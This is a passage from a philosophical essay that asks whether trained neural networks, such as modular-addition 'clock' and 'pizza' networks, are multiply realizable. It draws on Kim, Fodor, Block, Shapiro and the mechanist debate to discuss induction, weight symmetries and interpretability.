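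The same could happen with networks. To take invented figures, suppose a given amount of noise causes errors in 60% of pizza networks and 10% of clock networks. In a sample with 40% pizzas, 30% of the networks will make errors. If someone changes the training settings so that 80% are pizzas, the error figure rises to 50%, although all the networks in both samples compute the same function. A researcher who knew only the function could not have predicted this increase. The difficulty doesn't arise if both algorithms are equally sensitive to noise, which an explanation of Batterman's kind would have to show.

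### Networks that make up for missing parts

Some AI safety researchers have argued that neural computations are multiply realizable, and that this limits what anyone can learn by breaking a network into causal parts. Part of their evidence comes from experiments by Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023) on the language model Chinchilla 7B. While the model recalled facts, the team measured how much each layer contributed directly to the answer, and how much the answer changed when they removed the layer. Removing some layers that made a large direct contribution had only a small effect, because other parts of the network compensated, typically restoring about 70% of the original output. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages backups.

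A network with a backup route for the same function shows a more radical kind of multiple realizability than two networks with different algorithms. The philosopher Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that a mental state might have several realizers even within one person's brain at a single moment, and such a network seems to be in a similar position. Backup routes also cause a practical problem, because researchers often test whether a part matters by removing it and observing the output. If another part takes over, they may wrongly conclude that the removed part did nothing.

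But the experiment doesn't show that explanations of networks belong at the level of function. The compensation restored only 70% of the output, and the backup route might work in much the same way as the original. More importantly, the researchers discovered the compensation by measuring and removing individual layers. Someone who observed only the intact model's answers would not have known that it had a backup, or what would happen if the backup failed too.

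## Kim's objection that multiply realized kinds do not support induction

Researchers can analyze only a few networks in detail, so their beliefs about the rest depend on induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Fodor needed induction to work for kinds such as money and pain, whose members may have nothing physical in common. Jaegwon Kim argued that if the members are that different, induction over them fails.

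### Projectibility

Examples support some generalizations better than others. If every piece of copper tested so far conducts electricity, the next piece probably will too. But if the first ten people in a room are all first-born or only children, that is no reason to expect the same of the eleventh. The generalization may be true of everyone in the room, but the only way to find out is to ask them all.

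The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a generalization projectible if its observed instances support its unobserved ones. He invented the word "grue" to show that projectibility depends on more than the evidence. Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second generalization implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue, while everyone expects them to be green.

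Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, traced projectibility to similarity. Observed emeralds are a guide to other emeralds because emeralds are alike in the relevant ways. Kim's counterexample is jade, which lacks this similarity because it is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. If geologists recorded millions of green samples of jade and then discovered that every one was jadeite, they would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. "Jade is green" is therefore two laws joined together, only one of which has been tested.

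Kim granted that the statement might still be true, and even that anything that was jade would have to be green. But he argued that one green piece of jade doesn't support the claim that the next piece will be green in the way that one green emerald supports the same claim about the next emerald.

Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates the reasoning with a medical example. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them also has "arthritis or lupus". If their cases confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, even if none of the 50,000 had lupus. The same reasoning would work for any other disease. The problem comes from joining unlike things, not from using "or", since emeralds can be divided into African and non-African ones and remain just as projectible.

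### Pain, causal powers and local reductions

Fodor argued that a list of all the physical realizers of a kind such as pain would be too disorderly to figure in a law. Kim asked why this doesn't count against pain itself, since by the laws of nature a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of the states on the list. Many functionalists define pain as a second-order property, the property of having some other property with the right causes and effects. Kim replied that if exactly three properties qualify, being in pain is just having the first, the second or the third, and that using one word for all three doesn't make them more alike.

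This leaves Fodor with a dilemma. If pain and the list are both kinds, the list can serve in a bridge law and the argument against reduction fails. If neither is a kind, there is no single science of pain. Kim found the second option more convincing. He imagined psychologists who have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. People react this way because of how their brains work, so the human evidence gives no reason to expect the same reaction in Martians whose brains work quite differently.

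Kim also argued more directly from two principles. The first is that science sorts things into kinds by their causal powers, that is, by what they can bring about. The second is that an instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it, since otherwise new powers would appear at the higher level with no physical source. So if the physical states that realize human and Martian pains have different causal powers, the pains belong to different scientific kinds.

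McClamrock (1993), in *Emergence Unscathed*, identified the step that sorts instances into kinds by their physical base as the most contentious part of Kim's argument. The step does seem hasty. A steel key and a brass key can open the same lock, but a magnet attracts only the steel one. Whether sorting by causal powers puts them in one kind or two therefore depends on which powers matter for the purpose.

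Kim thought psychology could still continue as a set of local theories, one for each type of physical structure, with each reducible to the physiology of that type. For example, one bridge law might be that *in humans* pain occurs when and only when a certain brain state does. One objection is that even two humans may differ too much for this. Kim replied that neuroscientists reasonably assume the differences are small. If they were large, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's brain, but the details might not be worth working out. For networks, the corresponding worry is that every training run produces its own mechanism, so that each local theory covers only one network.

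Temperature is a respectable precedent for local reductions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, but the temperature of a solid depends on how its molecules vibrate in a lattice, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. But the example also creates a difficulty for Kim, because heat flows from a hotter body to a colder one whether the bodies are gases or solids, and nobody thinks the law needs fresh confirmation for each new material. So different realizers prevent induction only when their differences affect the property in question.

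### The jade argument for adders

Kim's paper is about minds, so this version of his argument is adapted to trained networks. An adder here is a network that gives the right answer to every sum on a clock with 59 hours. A hypothetical laboratory trains a thousand adders with the same settings, and all of them happen to be plain pizzas. The laboratory finds that every one has the pizza's usual weakness, which is being least confident when the two hours being added are nearly opposite, and concludes that adders in general have it.

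The next adder comes from another laboratory and is a clock, so its right answers have the same lead for every pair. The generalization is therefore false, even though all thousand earlier adders supported it. This is worse for induction than Kim's jade case, where the geologists had no evidence about nephrite but their conclusion about it could still have been true.

The failure depends partly on how the laboratory got its sample. If half of all adders were clocks and the laboratory had drawn only 20 at random, the chance of missing every clock would have been about one in a million. So Kim's argument doesn't rule out induction from a random sample of a mixed kind. But adders have no fixed population to sample, because people keep training new ones with new settings, which changes the proportions. Like a thousand pieces of jade from one mine, a thousand networks from one laboratory may all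 be of one type.

Some facts do hold for all adders, and a few of them go beyond a restatement of the sums. For example, no adder can give two hours the same embedding, because it would then treat them as the same hour and get one of them wrong. Nor can an adder score the candidates by adding a number that depends only on the first hour to a number that depends only on the second. To see why, suppose that one did:

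1. Add up the scores of the right answers for all 3,481 pairs.
2. Add up the scores of the answers that are one hour too late, again for all the pairs.
3. For any given first hour, the right answer runs through all 59 candidates as the second hour changes, and so does the answer that is one hour too late. Both totals therefore contain the same numbers for the first hour. By the same reasoning, they contain the same numbers for the second hour, so they are equal.
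4. But in a network that is always right, every right answer scores higher than the answer one hour too late. The first total would have to be larger, which is a contradiction.

Every adder must therefore do more than add separate contributions from its two inputs. The clock multiplies, and the pizza takes absolute values. This constraint on mechanisms applies even to adders that nobody has built yet, and anyone can establish it without examining a network's internals, as autonomy requires. However, it comes from a proof and not from induction, so it doesn't answer Kim's objection. It also doesn't show how an adder will respond to noise or which sums it will get wrong first.

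### Fodor, and Antony and Levine

Fodor answered Kim in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997). According to Block, Fodor distinguished between closed and open disjunctions. Jade is a closed disjunction because only jadeite and nephrite could be jade. Glass treated to look and behave like jade would still not be jade. Pain is an open disjunction because a creature made of silicon could be in pain, even if none exists. Fodor therefore thought jade was a poor model for pain, since pain is a multiply realized kind and jade is just two things with one name.

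Adders are like pain in this respect, because any network that gets all the sums right is an adder, whatever happens inside it. But this doesn't justify the inference from pizzas to clocks. Block thinks the distinction strengthens Kim's case, since it is even harder to project a finding across a list that has no end. This is a practical problem for adders. Nobody knows which algorithms most of Zhong and colleagues' successful one-layer networks use, so a finding that held for every clock and every pizza could still fail for those networks.

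Fodor also had a simpler reply. The special sciences do contain reliable regularities despite the variety of the underlying mechanisms, so an argument that they can't must be mistaken. Loewer notes that Fodor admitted he didn't know why the regularities hold despite this variety. The reply has some force for economics, which has a long record of such regularities, but less for adders, because someone would first have to find regularities that hold for all of them.

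Newman's *Global Explanatory Reduction* describes the position in Antony and Levine's *Reduction with autonomy* (1997) as a form of reductionism that preserves the autonomy of the mental by making mental properties second-order. For networks, this would mean that being an adder is a real property, that of having some mechanism that produces the right sums. That seems reasonable, and it avoids the odd conclusion that adders have nothing in common. But it doesn't resolve the question of induction, because knowing that a network has some mechanism for adding isn't enough to predict how large its lead will be on opposite hours.

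### Block and Papineau on selection

Block's reply is more useful here because he gives reasons why different realizers might share properties beyond the function. One is his Disney Principle. Teacups can think in Disney films, but in reality the laws of nature limit what a thinking thing could be made of and how it could be organized. More demanding functions can be carried out in fewer ways. The proof about adders is a small mathematical example, since it rules out a class of possible mechanisms.

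Another reason is that processes such as natural selection, learning and deliberate design produce similar results from different starting points. Pens work in various ways, but none dissolve in ink, because nobody would keep making pens that did. Block notes that David Papineau had made a similar point about selection in *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993). It would be a strange coincidence if many unlike mechanisms all had the same effect, unless each had been selected for that effect.

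Block therefore separates two sorts of properties. D properties, as he calls them, result from selection, learning or design working within the limits that nature sets. His best example comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that the probability of an animal or person treating a new stimulus like a familiar one falls exponentially with the psychological distance between the two. This holds for pigeons looking at colours and for people listening to Morse code. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build a creature this way, given a few simple assumptions about its needs. Block expects the next evolved creature to show the same curve, whatever its brain is like.

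Realization properties are peculiarities of one mechanism. For example, during the Second World War, pilots in unpressurized planes felt pain from old dental work when their sinuses expanded. Evolution is very unlikely to have selected for this effect, so there is little reason to expect it in a creature whose pain has a different physical basis.

A kind can therefore be projectible for some properties and not for others, and to different degrees. Block thinks this undermines the question of whether pain simply is or isn't a kind, which Fodor and Kim both took for granted. Even jade is somewhat projectible, since two minerals that look alike are a little more likely to be alike in other ways.

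On this view, the laboratory chose the wrong sort of property. A pizza network's weakness on opposite hours looks like a realization property, because it comes from the network's use of midpoints and not from the task. The clearest example is the network's complete failure on some sums after Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of its circles. Training had never exposed the network to that condition, just as evolution had never exposed people to unpressurized planes.

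Rosenberg (2001) drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same facts about selection. He agreed that selection produces multiple realization, but he argued that it leaves causal differences between the realizers that are large enough, in the long run, to obstruct laws. Selection acts on effects, so mechanisms with the same effect can differ in every other way. If he is right, D properties may include little more than the function itself and a few closely related properties.

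### Is training a kind of selection?

Block includes learning among the processes that create similarities. His example is children who learn fractions from different teaching methods and end up with the same mental structures. Training without regularization resembles selection in that the loss depends only on a network's outputs.

But the loss usually reflects more than whether the answer is right. With the standard loss for tasks like this one, a sum adds more to the loss when the right answer has only a small lead, so gradient descent keeps increasing the smallest leads even after the network gets every sum right. This would make evenly spread confidence a D property. It might also explain the extra circles with doubled frequency that Yip and colleagues found, which even out a pizza's leads. Block warns, however, that such explanations are easy to invent. One can argue that evolution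 made pain distracting so that people would attend to an injury, but also that it should have avoided this, because someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle needs to concentrate on the bear. The extra circles could likewise be a by-product of how the ReLU units work, and only further experiments could settle the question.

Training also differs from natural selection in ways that matter for induction. Selection works on a population of variants, while gradient descent changes a single network in small steps from a random start, so the result depends on the starting point and on which changes the architecture makes easy. Weight decay acts directly on the weights, regardless of the outputs, so it can make mechanisms more alike in a way that selection for outputs could not, as with the smallest-weight solutions that Braun and colleagues analyzed.

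Block points out that even a peculiarity of human pain could turn up in another species if both had inherited it from a common ancestor. Networks with the same architecture and training settings are related in a similar way. A property they share may come from their common setup rather than from the function, in which case it won't carry over to an adder built differently.

### What each side predicts

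Experiments on adders could distinguish these views. Suppose researchers measure how much a given amount of noise in the weights reduces accuracy, using only pizza networks, and then predict the effect in new networks. If Kim is right and the two algorithms are different kinds, the predictions should be good for new pizza networks, but for clock networks they should be no better than guesses made without testing any adder. For Fodor to be right, at least one finding about noise, or about another property that isn't part of the definition of an adder, must generalize from pizza networks to clock networks and to adders with other architectures and training methods.

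If training plays the role of selection, Block's view implies that the weakness of intact pizza networks on nearly opposite hours should shrink during training without strong weight decay, until their leads are almost as even as a clock network's. But the difference should return when researchers remove all but one of the circles.

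## The view that most differences between realizers are trivial

Fodor and Kim drew opposite conclusions from multiple realization, but both assumed it was common. Other philosophers doubt this, arguing that in most of the standard examples either the differences are irrelevant to the function or the functions aren't really the same. If trained networks are like this too, two adders with very different weights may still share a mechanism, in which case findings about one would carry over to the other.

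### Corkscrews

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro made the argument with corkscrews in *Multiple Realizations*, a paper from 2000. A waiter's corkscrew, which has one hinged lever, can be steel or aluminium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro considered the two identical "relative to the properties that make them suitable for removing corks", so the difference in metal doesn't make them different realizations of a corkscrew. A corkscrew with two levers is a different realization because it works on a different mechanical principle, applying force to the cork in another way.

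Shapiro then posed a dilemma. If two realizers share most of the properties that matter for the function, they are not really distinct. If they share few, hardly any laws will be true of both, and those laws will be "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. The second half is too strong for adders. Every adder must do more than add separate contributions from its two hours, which is not a dull fact, though there may not be many others like it.

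### Four conditions for multiple realization

Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), turned the idea into a test. Things of type A and things of type B are multiple realizers of a kind if they meet four conditions:

1. One scientific classification, for example by function, puts the As and the Bs in the same kind.
2. Another classification, for example by mechanism, puts them in different kinds.
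3. The features that separate the As from the Bs in the second classification are among those that put them together in the first.
4. The difference between the As and the Bs is not just the individual variation that the first classification already allows within a kind.

The corkscrews meet the third condition, though it sounds paradoxical. The two designs differ in their levers, and the levers also enable each to pull a cork. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour fail this condition because colour doesn't help to remove corks. Two waiter's corkscrews with handles of slightly different lengths meet it, since length affects leverage, but they fail the fourth condition because small differences in length are differences between individuals of one kind.

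Polger and Shapiro accept that the camera eyes of mammals and the compound eyes of insects are multiple realizers, but they think such cases are rarer than philosophers have assumed. In *Bird Brains* (2017), they discuss hearing in mammals and birds, which seems an ideal example. Mammals process sound in the neocortex, whose cells form layers. Birds have no neocortex and process sound in a structure whose cells form ball-like clusters. But in 1969, the neuroscientist Harvey Karten concluded that the cells and circuits in the two structures are directly comparable. The cells have similar shapes and connect in nearly the same pattern. On this reading, mammals and birds hear by the same kind of mechanism, and whether the cells lie in layers or clusters matters little.

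Polger and Shapiro handle other cases by dividing the function. Sea slugs, mice and humans all have memory, despite their very different nervous systems. As Levin explains in her review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, they reply that "memory" covers several distinct psychological kinds, which go with different physical ones. This reply needs independent evidence, because if every newly discovered difference in mechanism justified dividing the function, no example could count as multiple realization. For networks, a fair rule would be to divide adders into two functional kinds only if they behave differently in some way researchers can measure from outside.

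Levin finds the four conditions plausible but worries that their proponents are too quick to count realizers as the same. They leave open that a silicon machine with a humanlike psychology might be relevantly similar to a brain. If similarity extends that far, she suggests, their view may be hard to distinguish from the functionalism they oppose. Mazviita Chirimuuta, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia also reports, worries about the fourth condition. Organisms often maintain a function while its underlying mechanisms change, and the condition would probably exclude many of these cases. Excluding them could hide an important fact about how living things work. The same concern applies to language models that compensate when researchers remove a layer.

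### Comparing functions and mechanisms at the same grain

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue that multiple realization seemed obvious because philosophers compared mental states coarsely and brains finely. If hunger is whatever makes an animal look for food, both humans and octopuses get hungry. But they look for different foods in different ways, so a finer description would count their hunger as two kinds of mental state. A coarser description of their brains might count their brain states as the same kind. Bechtel and Mundale expect mental states and brain states to match mostly one to one when both are described in the same detail.

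Bechtel and Mundale support this with the practice of neuroscience. Korbinian Brodmann, whose early twentieth-century map of the human brain has 47 areas, studied 55 species and gave the same numbers to areas that he thought corresponded. Later researchers distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque monkey, largely to understand human vision. Researchers also average brain scans over many people, and Bechtel and Mundale note that nothing would survive the averaging if human brains didn't have a great deal in common. These practices show that brains are similar enough for many purposes, but not that every function has a single mechanism, since averaging would also hide a minority of people whose brains did the task differently.

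The warning about grain applies to networks. Suppose someone says that two networks do the same thing because both get every sum right, but work differently because their weights differ. That person is describing function coarsely and mechanism finely. A fairer comparison would describe both in similar detail, pairing exact logits with weights or accuracy with general method.

But describing function and mechanism at the same grain doesn't guarantee that they match one to one. Bechtel and Mundale think that where different brain activity seems to make no mental difference, a finer look at the mental states will usually reveal one. For some networks, there is provably no difference in function to find. The two-weight networks that multiply by 2 and 3 or by 1 and 6 have exactly the same output for every input, so the sceptic has to argue that the difference in mechanism doesn't matter.

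### Rich functions leave less choice

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that Putnam's bet looked good only because philosophers had too simple a picture of what brains do. A silicon chip could easily replace a neuron that only fired or didn't fire, but brain cells also communicate through diffusing gases, for example, and through molecules involved in the cells' energy supply. They also change their own structure as they work. A replacement would have to do all these things at the right speed, and the more it has to do, the fewer materials would work. Block made a similar point with his Disney Principle, but Cao supports it with details from neuroscience.

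Even properties without a function may be fixed. The brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, yet Cao thinks it plausible that no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does. If so, a green brain with the same functions would be impossible in practice, even though colour is as irrelevant to how a brain functions as it is to how a corkscrew does.

Cao also separates the form of an answer from the process that produces it. A chess computer can display its move on a screen, speak it or move the piece. This variety exists because people can translate one form into another, and it doesn't show that there are many ways to work out the move.

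The argument is about whole minds in ordinary life. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about multiple realization for narrow abilities under restricted conditions, and mentions neural network models as fairly successful alternative realizations. Modular addition is about as narrow as a task can be, so different mechanisms for it are compatible with Cao's view. If the argument extends to networks at all, it suggests that a network that must hold conversations and write programs can work in fewer ways than one that only does modular addition. But such a network also has many more parts, so there could be more ways to divide the work among them.

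### Realized by what?

Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett defend multiple realization against the sceptics. Their account in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences* starts from the relation between a whole and its parts. Nerve cells, for example, have channels that let potassium ions through quickly and block other ions. A channel consists of several large proteins, which shift when the voltage changes and together form a gate. The proteins' properties and arrangement give the channel its ability to filter ions, which no single protein has, and these properties realize that ability.

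Gillett argued that Shapiro had also assumed that the realizing properties belong to the same object as the function. Steel and aluminium corkscrews, for example, are alike at the level of the whole tool, since both are rigid. But their rigidity depends on how their atoms bond, and iron atoms are not aluminium atoms, so the same rigidity has two realizers one level down. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether something is multiply realized without specifying the level of the realizers. Adders could likewise share an algorithm and still be multiply realized at the level of weights.

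Aizawa and Gillett believe that human psychological properties have many different neural realizers. They cite the visual cortex, where neighbouring patches of cells respond to lines at different angles. The layout of these patches varies from one macaque to the next, and some of the tiny spines through which neurons receive signals appear or vanish over months. Aizawa and Gillett admit that neuroscientists can't yet link such variation to a particular mental ability. Polger and Shapiro could reply that it is individual variation, like differences in the length of a handle. They said the same about the light-sensitive proteins in the human eye, which vary among people with normal colour vision.

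Aizawa's work on what he calls compensatory differences is a better answer to Shapiro's dilemma. When several properties jointly produce a result, a change in one can make up for a change in another, so the result can be exactly the same even though the properties that matter for it differ. The network that multiplies by 2 and 3 and the one that multiplies by 1 and 6 differ in this way.

The disagreement continues. Levin thinks Aizawa and Gillett make multiple realization too easy, while Aizawa (2022), in *Polger and Shapiro on realization and multiple realization*, rejects his opponents' account of realization itself. But the two sides are closer than they seem on whether psychologists can ignore the brain. Aizawa and Gillett think multiple realization gives psychologists and neuroscientists more reason to check their theories against each other, so someone can accept that realizers are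 diverse without accepting Fodor's claim of autonomy.

### Which differences between weights are trivial?

These philosophers' criteria help to classify changes to a network's weights, although that was not their purpose. The most obvious change is to reorder the units of a hidden layer. If each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the inputs to the next layer add up to the same totals. A layer of 128 units has 128! possible orders, which is about 4 × 10²¹⁵, so two independently trained networks will almost never have their units in the same order. This difference is as trivial as the colour of a corkscrew, because a unit's position in the order does nothing to produce the output. Karten similarly thought it mattered little whether a bird's cells lay in layers or clusters.

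ReLU units also allow rescaling. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the output unchanged. For example, if a unit receives an input of 3 through a weight of 2 and passes on its result through a weight of 5, it contributes 3 × 2 × 5 = 30. With c = 10, the weights become 20 and 0.5, and the contribution is still 30.

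But an error of 0.1 in the outgoing weight now has a larger effect, changing the original unit's contribution from 30 to 30.6 and the rescaled unit's from 30 to 36. An error in the incoming weight has a smaller effect than before, but the reduction is too small to compensate. If both weights have small independent errors of the same typical size, the expected squared error in the contribution is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 29 for the original unit and 400.25 for the rescaled one. It would be lowest, at 20, if both weights were √10. Braun and colleagues found that rescaled networks for classifying handwritten digits also lost accuracy faster than the originals when the weights were noisy. Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights too, so training with it favours some of these equivalent networks over others.

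Linear networks have more freedom, as the elephant example showed, because any invertible matrix G can be inserted after the first layer and undone in the second. For example, suppose a network passes its two inputs on unchanged and then adds them. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the hidden representations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. If G turns each hidden pair (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ + 3h₂, h₂), the representations become (1, 0) and (3, 1), only about 18° apart. The outgoing weights change from (1, 1) to (1, −2), and both inputs still give an output of 1. But equal independent errors in the two hidden numbers now cause 2.5 times as much squared error in the output.

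If G is a rotation, it preserves angles and distances but mixes the units. A unit that responded only to the first input may then respond to both. This matters to a researcher looking for units with a clear meaning, but not to one who only compares distances between representations.

| Change that keeps every output | What single units respond to | Distances between hidden representations | Average effect of noise in the weights |
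|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | Same | Same | Same |
| Rescaling ReLU units | Same, at a different strength | Can change | Can change |
| Rotation, in a linear layer | Can change | Same | Same |
| Any invertible G, in a linear layer | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Reordering doesn't change how a network works. The other three keep the same function on every possible input but can still change something researchers care about. So whether a difference is trivial depends not only on whether the function stays the same but also on the purpose of the comparison, as Bechtel and Mundale said of brains. Polger and Shapiro's conditions don't remove this dependence, because their second condition relies on an established way of sorting mechanisms into kinds. Interpretability researchers have nothing as settled as neuroscientists' maps of brain areas and types of cells.

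A general matrix G usually doesn't work across a ReLU layer, because mixing numbers before a ReLU has a different effect from mixing them afterwards. But it can work in a standard transformer's attention, which compares two positions using two weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them.

### How far the function determines the weights

For some networks, almost no other differences are possible. In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved this for networks with one hidden layer, a single output and tanh units, which squeeze any number into the range between −1 and 1. He assumed that no unit is idle and that no two units can be merged into one. If two such networks give the same output for every input, they have the same number of units and the same weights, apart from the order of the units and some signs. The signs can differ because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the sign of every weight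 into and out of a unit doesn't change the network's output. In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993), Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag proved a similar theorem for networks whose units feed back into one another.

ReLU networks show why outputs can reveal so much. The output of a ReLU unit has a kink where its input crosses zero. With one hidden layer, the kink normally appears at the same place in the network's output, where an observer could find it without looking inside. But the kink doesn't show on which side of it the unit is active, and this allows a less obvious symmetry:

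ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−x − y) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x + y)

The two sides are equal because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so their difference is x + y − (x + y) = 0. For x = 3 and y = −1, the three units on the left return 3, 0 and 0, and those on the right return 0, 1 and 2. Both sets add up to 3, but no reordering or rescaling turns one set of units into the other.

Elisenda Grigsby, Kathryn Lindsey and David Rolnick studied such cases in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023). They proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, at least some settings of the weights have no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. Their experiments with untrained networks suggested that hidden symmetries become more common as networks get deeper and rarer as they get wider.

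These theorems are the best support for the sceptics because they leave little room for different mechanisms behind one function. But they apply only to networks with the same architecture and exactly the same output on every possible input. Clock and pizza networks only need to agree on which of 59 candidates scores highest for each of 3,481 input pairs, and their logits differ, so the theorems don't show that the networks share a mechanism.

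### Matching the units of trained networks

Researchers have also tested how much of the difference between trained networks is just a difference in the order of their units. To do this, they average two networks weight by weight. Suppose two networks both compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but with the units in opposite orders. Their incoming weights are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which average to (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs zero for every x. Swapping the units of one network first makes the two identical, so averaging them changes nothing.

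Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the loss along the straight line between their weights never rises much above the losses at the two ends. In 2022, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that networks trained independently on the same task will usually have this property once their units are in matching order. In *Git Re-Basin*, Samuel Ainsworth, Jonathan Hayase and Siddhartha Srinivasa then developed methods for finding that order and used them to connect independently trained image classifiers without any rise in loss.

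That result held for very wide networks, but the loss rose more along the path between narrower ones. The team also constructed an example in which no reordering works. Keller Jordan and colleagues found that part of the rise comes from the averaging itself, because the average of two imperfectly matched units varies less than either unit. Correcting for this lowered the loss considerably.

Differences other than order can also raise the loss. The ReLU unit with weights 2 and 5 has the same function as the one with weights 20 and 0.5, but halfway between them the weights are 11 and 2.75. Their product is 30.25 instead of 10, so the output is about three times too large. Transformers allow more kinds of equivalent weights. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Alexander Theus and colleagues, 2025) extended the matching from reordering to rotations and other invertible matrices.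 The team found paths with little or no rise in loss between independently trained image transformers, and also between copies of the language model GPT-2. This supports a broader version of the conjecture, but only if changes such as G count as trivial.

Some differences between networks remain even when their units already correspond. Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues took many copies of one language model and trained them further on the same tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The copies' units already corresponded because they had a common starting point. The trained models still fell into clusters. Loss was low along straight lines between the weights of models in the same cluster and high along lines between clusters. Special test sentences showed that models in one cluster largely ignored word order, while those in another used rules of thumb about sentence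 structure.

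## Whether functional explanations are incomplete mechanistic ones

Most of the philosophers discussed so far treat functional and mechanistic explanations as distinct and disagree about which supports generalizations. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argued instead that a functional explanation is an incomplete mechanistic one. If they are right, researchers don't have to choose between the two, but fully explaining a network requires looking inside it.

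### Functional analysis

Piccinini and Craver's target was functional analysis, which Robert Cummins described in *The Nature of Psychological Explanation* (1983). A functional analysis explains a capacity by breaking it into simpler capacities and giving the order in which the system exercises them. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (Weiskopf, 2011) recounts one of Cummins's examples. The afterimage of a bright lamp, projected onto a wall, seems to shrink as the viewer walks towards the wall. Cummins explains this by saying that the viewer can register the size of an image on her retina, judge the distance to the wall, and work out an object's size from the two. The afterimage always covers the same area of the retina, and an object that covers that area from one metre away must be half as wide as one that covers it from two.

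This explains the shrinking without mentioning any part of the eye or brain. Cummins attributed the simpler capacities to the whole person, but he still wanted separate evidence for them. For example, someone who explains a child's ability to divide in terms of copying, multiplying and adding numbers should check that the child can do each of these.

### From functional analysis to mechanism sketch

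A mechanistic explanation of the shrinking afterimage would name the parts involved, what each of them does and how they work together. Piccinini and Craver's argument that a functional analysis is already an explanation of this kind, with the parts left blank, goes roughly as follows:

1. A functional analysis says that a system does something by carrying out simpler steps in a certain order.
2. A step can't happen unless something carries it out. If the analysis is true, the system must have parts, or groups of parts, that carry out the steps.
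3. The steps limit what these parts could be. A step that stores a number, for example, needs something that stays in one state until a later step uses it.
4. An analysis with no connection to parts would be an arbitrary way of dividing up the capacity, or an account of how some other system might have it.
5. A functional analysis that explains how a system works is therefore a partial description of its mechanism, and filling in the parts completes it.

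Critics accept that every activity involves objects, as Rumana (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, but they deny that an explanation therefore has to mention those objects.

The fourth premise depends on a distinction between how-possibly explanations, which describe how a system could do something, and how-actually explanations, which describe how it actually does it. The subtraction |cos t| − |sin t| is a how-possibly explanation of how a ReLU layer doubles an angle, but trained pizza networks use many units with different preferred directions. Craver thinks we cannot tell the two kinds of explanation apart without referring to parts.

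Weiskopf replies that the difference lies in the evidence. Even a correct guess about how a system works remains a how-possibly explanation until someone has tested it, and it is possible to test the steps without testing the parts. Weiskopf also objects that "sketch" covers two kinds of shortcoming, omission and error, and that only error is a serious fault. A description of the hippocampus as three connected regions leaves out their cells but is correct as far as it goes, while a description that included a fourth region would be wrong.

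In *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, Barberis finds three claims in Piccinini and Craver's position: that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are explanations of the same kind, that functional analysis is a kind of mechanistic explanation, and that functional analyses are unsatisfactory sketches. Someone could accept the first two and still think that a sketch is sometimes enough.

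### Models with components that the brain lacks

Weiskopf's main argument concerns models in psychology that do have causally connected components. One of them, JIM, recognizes objects by breaking them down into simple solid shapes such as blocks, cylinders and cones. Its seven layers detect edges, then corners and other features, then the shapes and their arrangement. Like people, it recognizes objects well when their size changes or they are mirrored, but less well when the picture is rotated.

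The brain may have no separate area for each of JIM's layers. The work of one layer could be spread over several areas that also do other things. Weiskopf thinks the model would still be correct, provided that some stable pattern of brain activity did each layer's job. JIM even includes links that can't exist, because they carry signals at infinite speed to make distant cells fire in step. Real brain regions do synchronize, so the links stand for something that happens, but no part of the brain corresponds to them. The model's designers didn't regard them as a gap to fill in later, and Weiskopf calls them a useful fiction.

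The mechanists David Kaplan and Craver hold that a model explains something only to the extent that its variables correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organization in the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations. By this standard, the infinitely fast links explain nothing, however well the model predicts behaviour.

The layers are a harder case, because a mechanist could count a pattern spread across many cells as a part. But if a part is just whatever performs the function, every true functional analysis satisfies the rule automatically. Egan, in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms*, therefore insists that the rule is meaningful only if parts are distinct structures that can be described in more than functional terms.

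### Explaining without naming parts

Lawrence Shapiro, in *Mechanism or Bust?* (2017), defended functional analysis with a memory experiment from the 1960s. The psychologist Saul Sternberg gave people a short list of numbers to remember, then showed them another number and asked whether it had been on the list. They took equally long to answer yes and no. If they had stopped at a match, a list of five would have taken three comparisons on average for a yes and five for a no. Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list even after finding a match. Shapiro argued that checking the whole list is enough to explain the equal times, however the brain does it.

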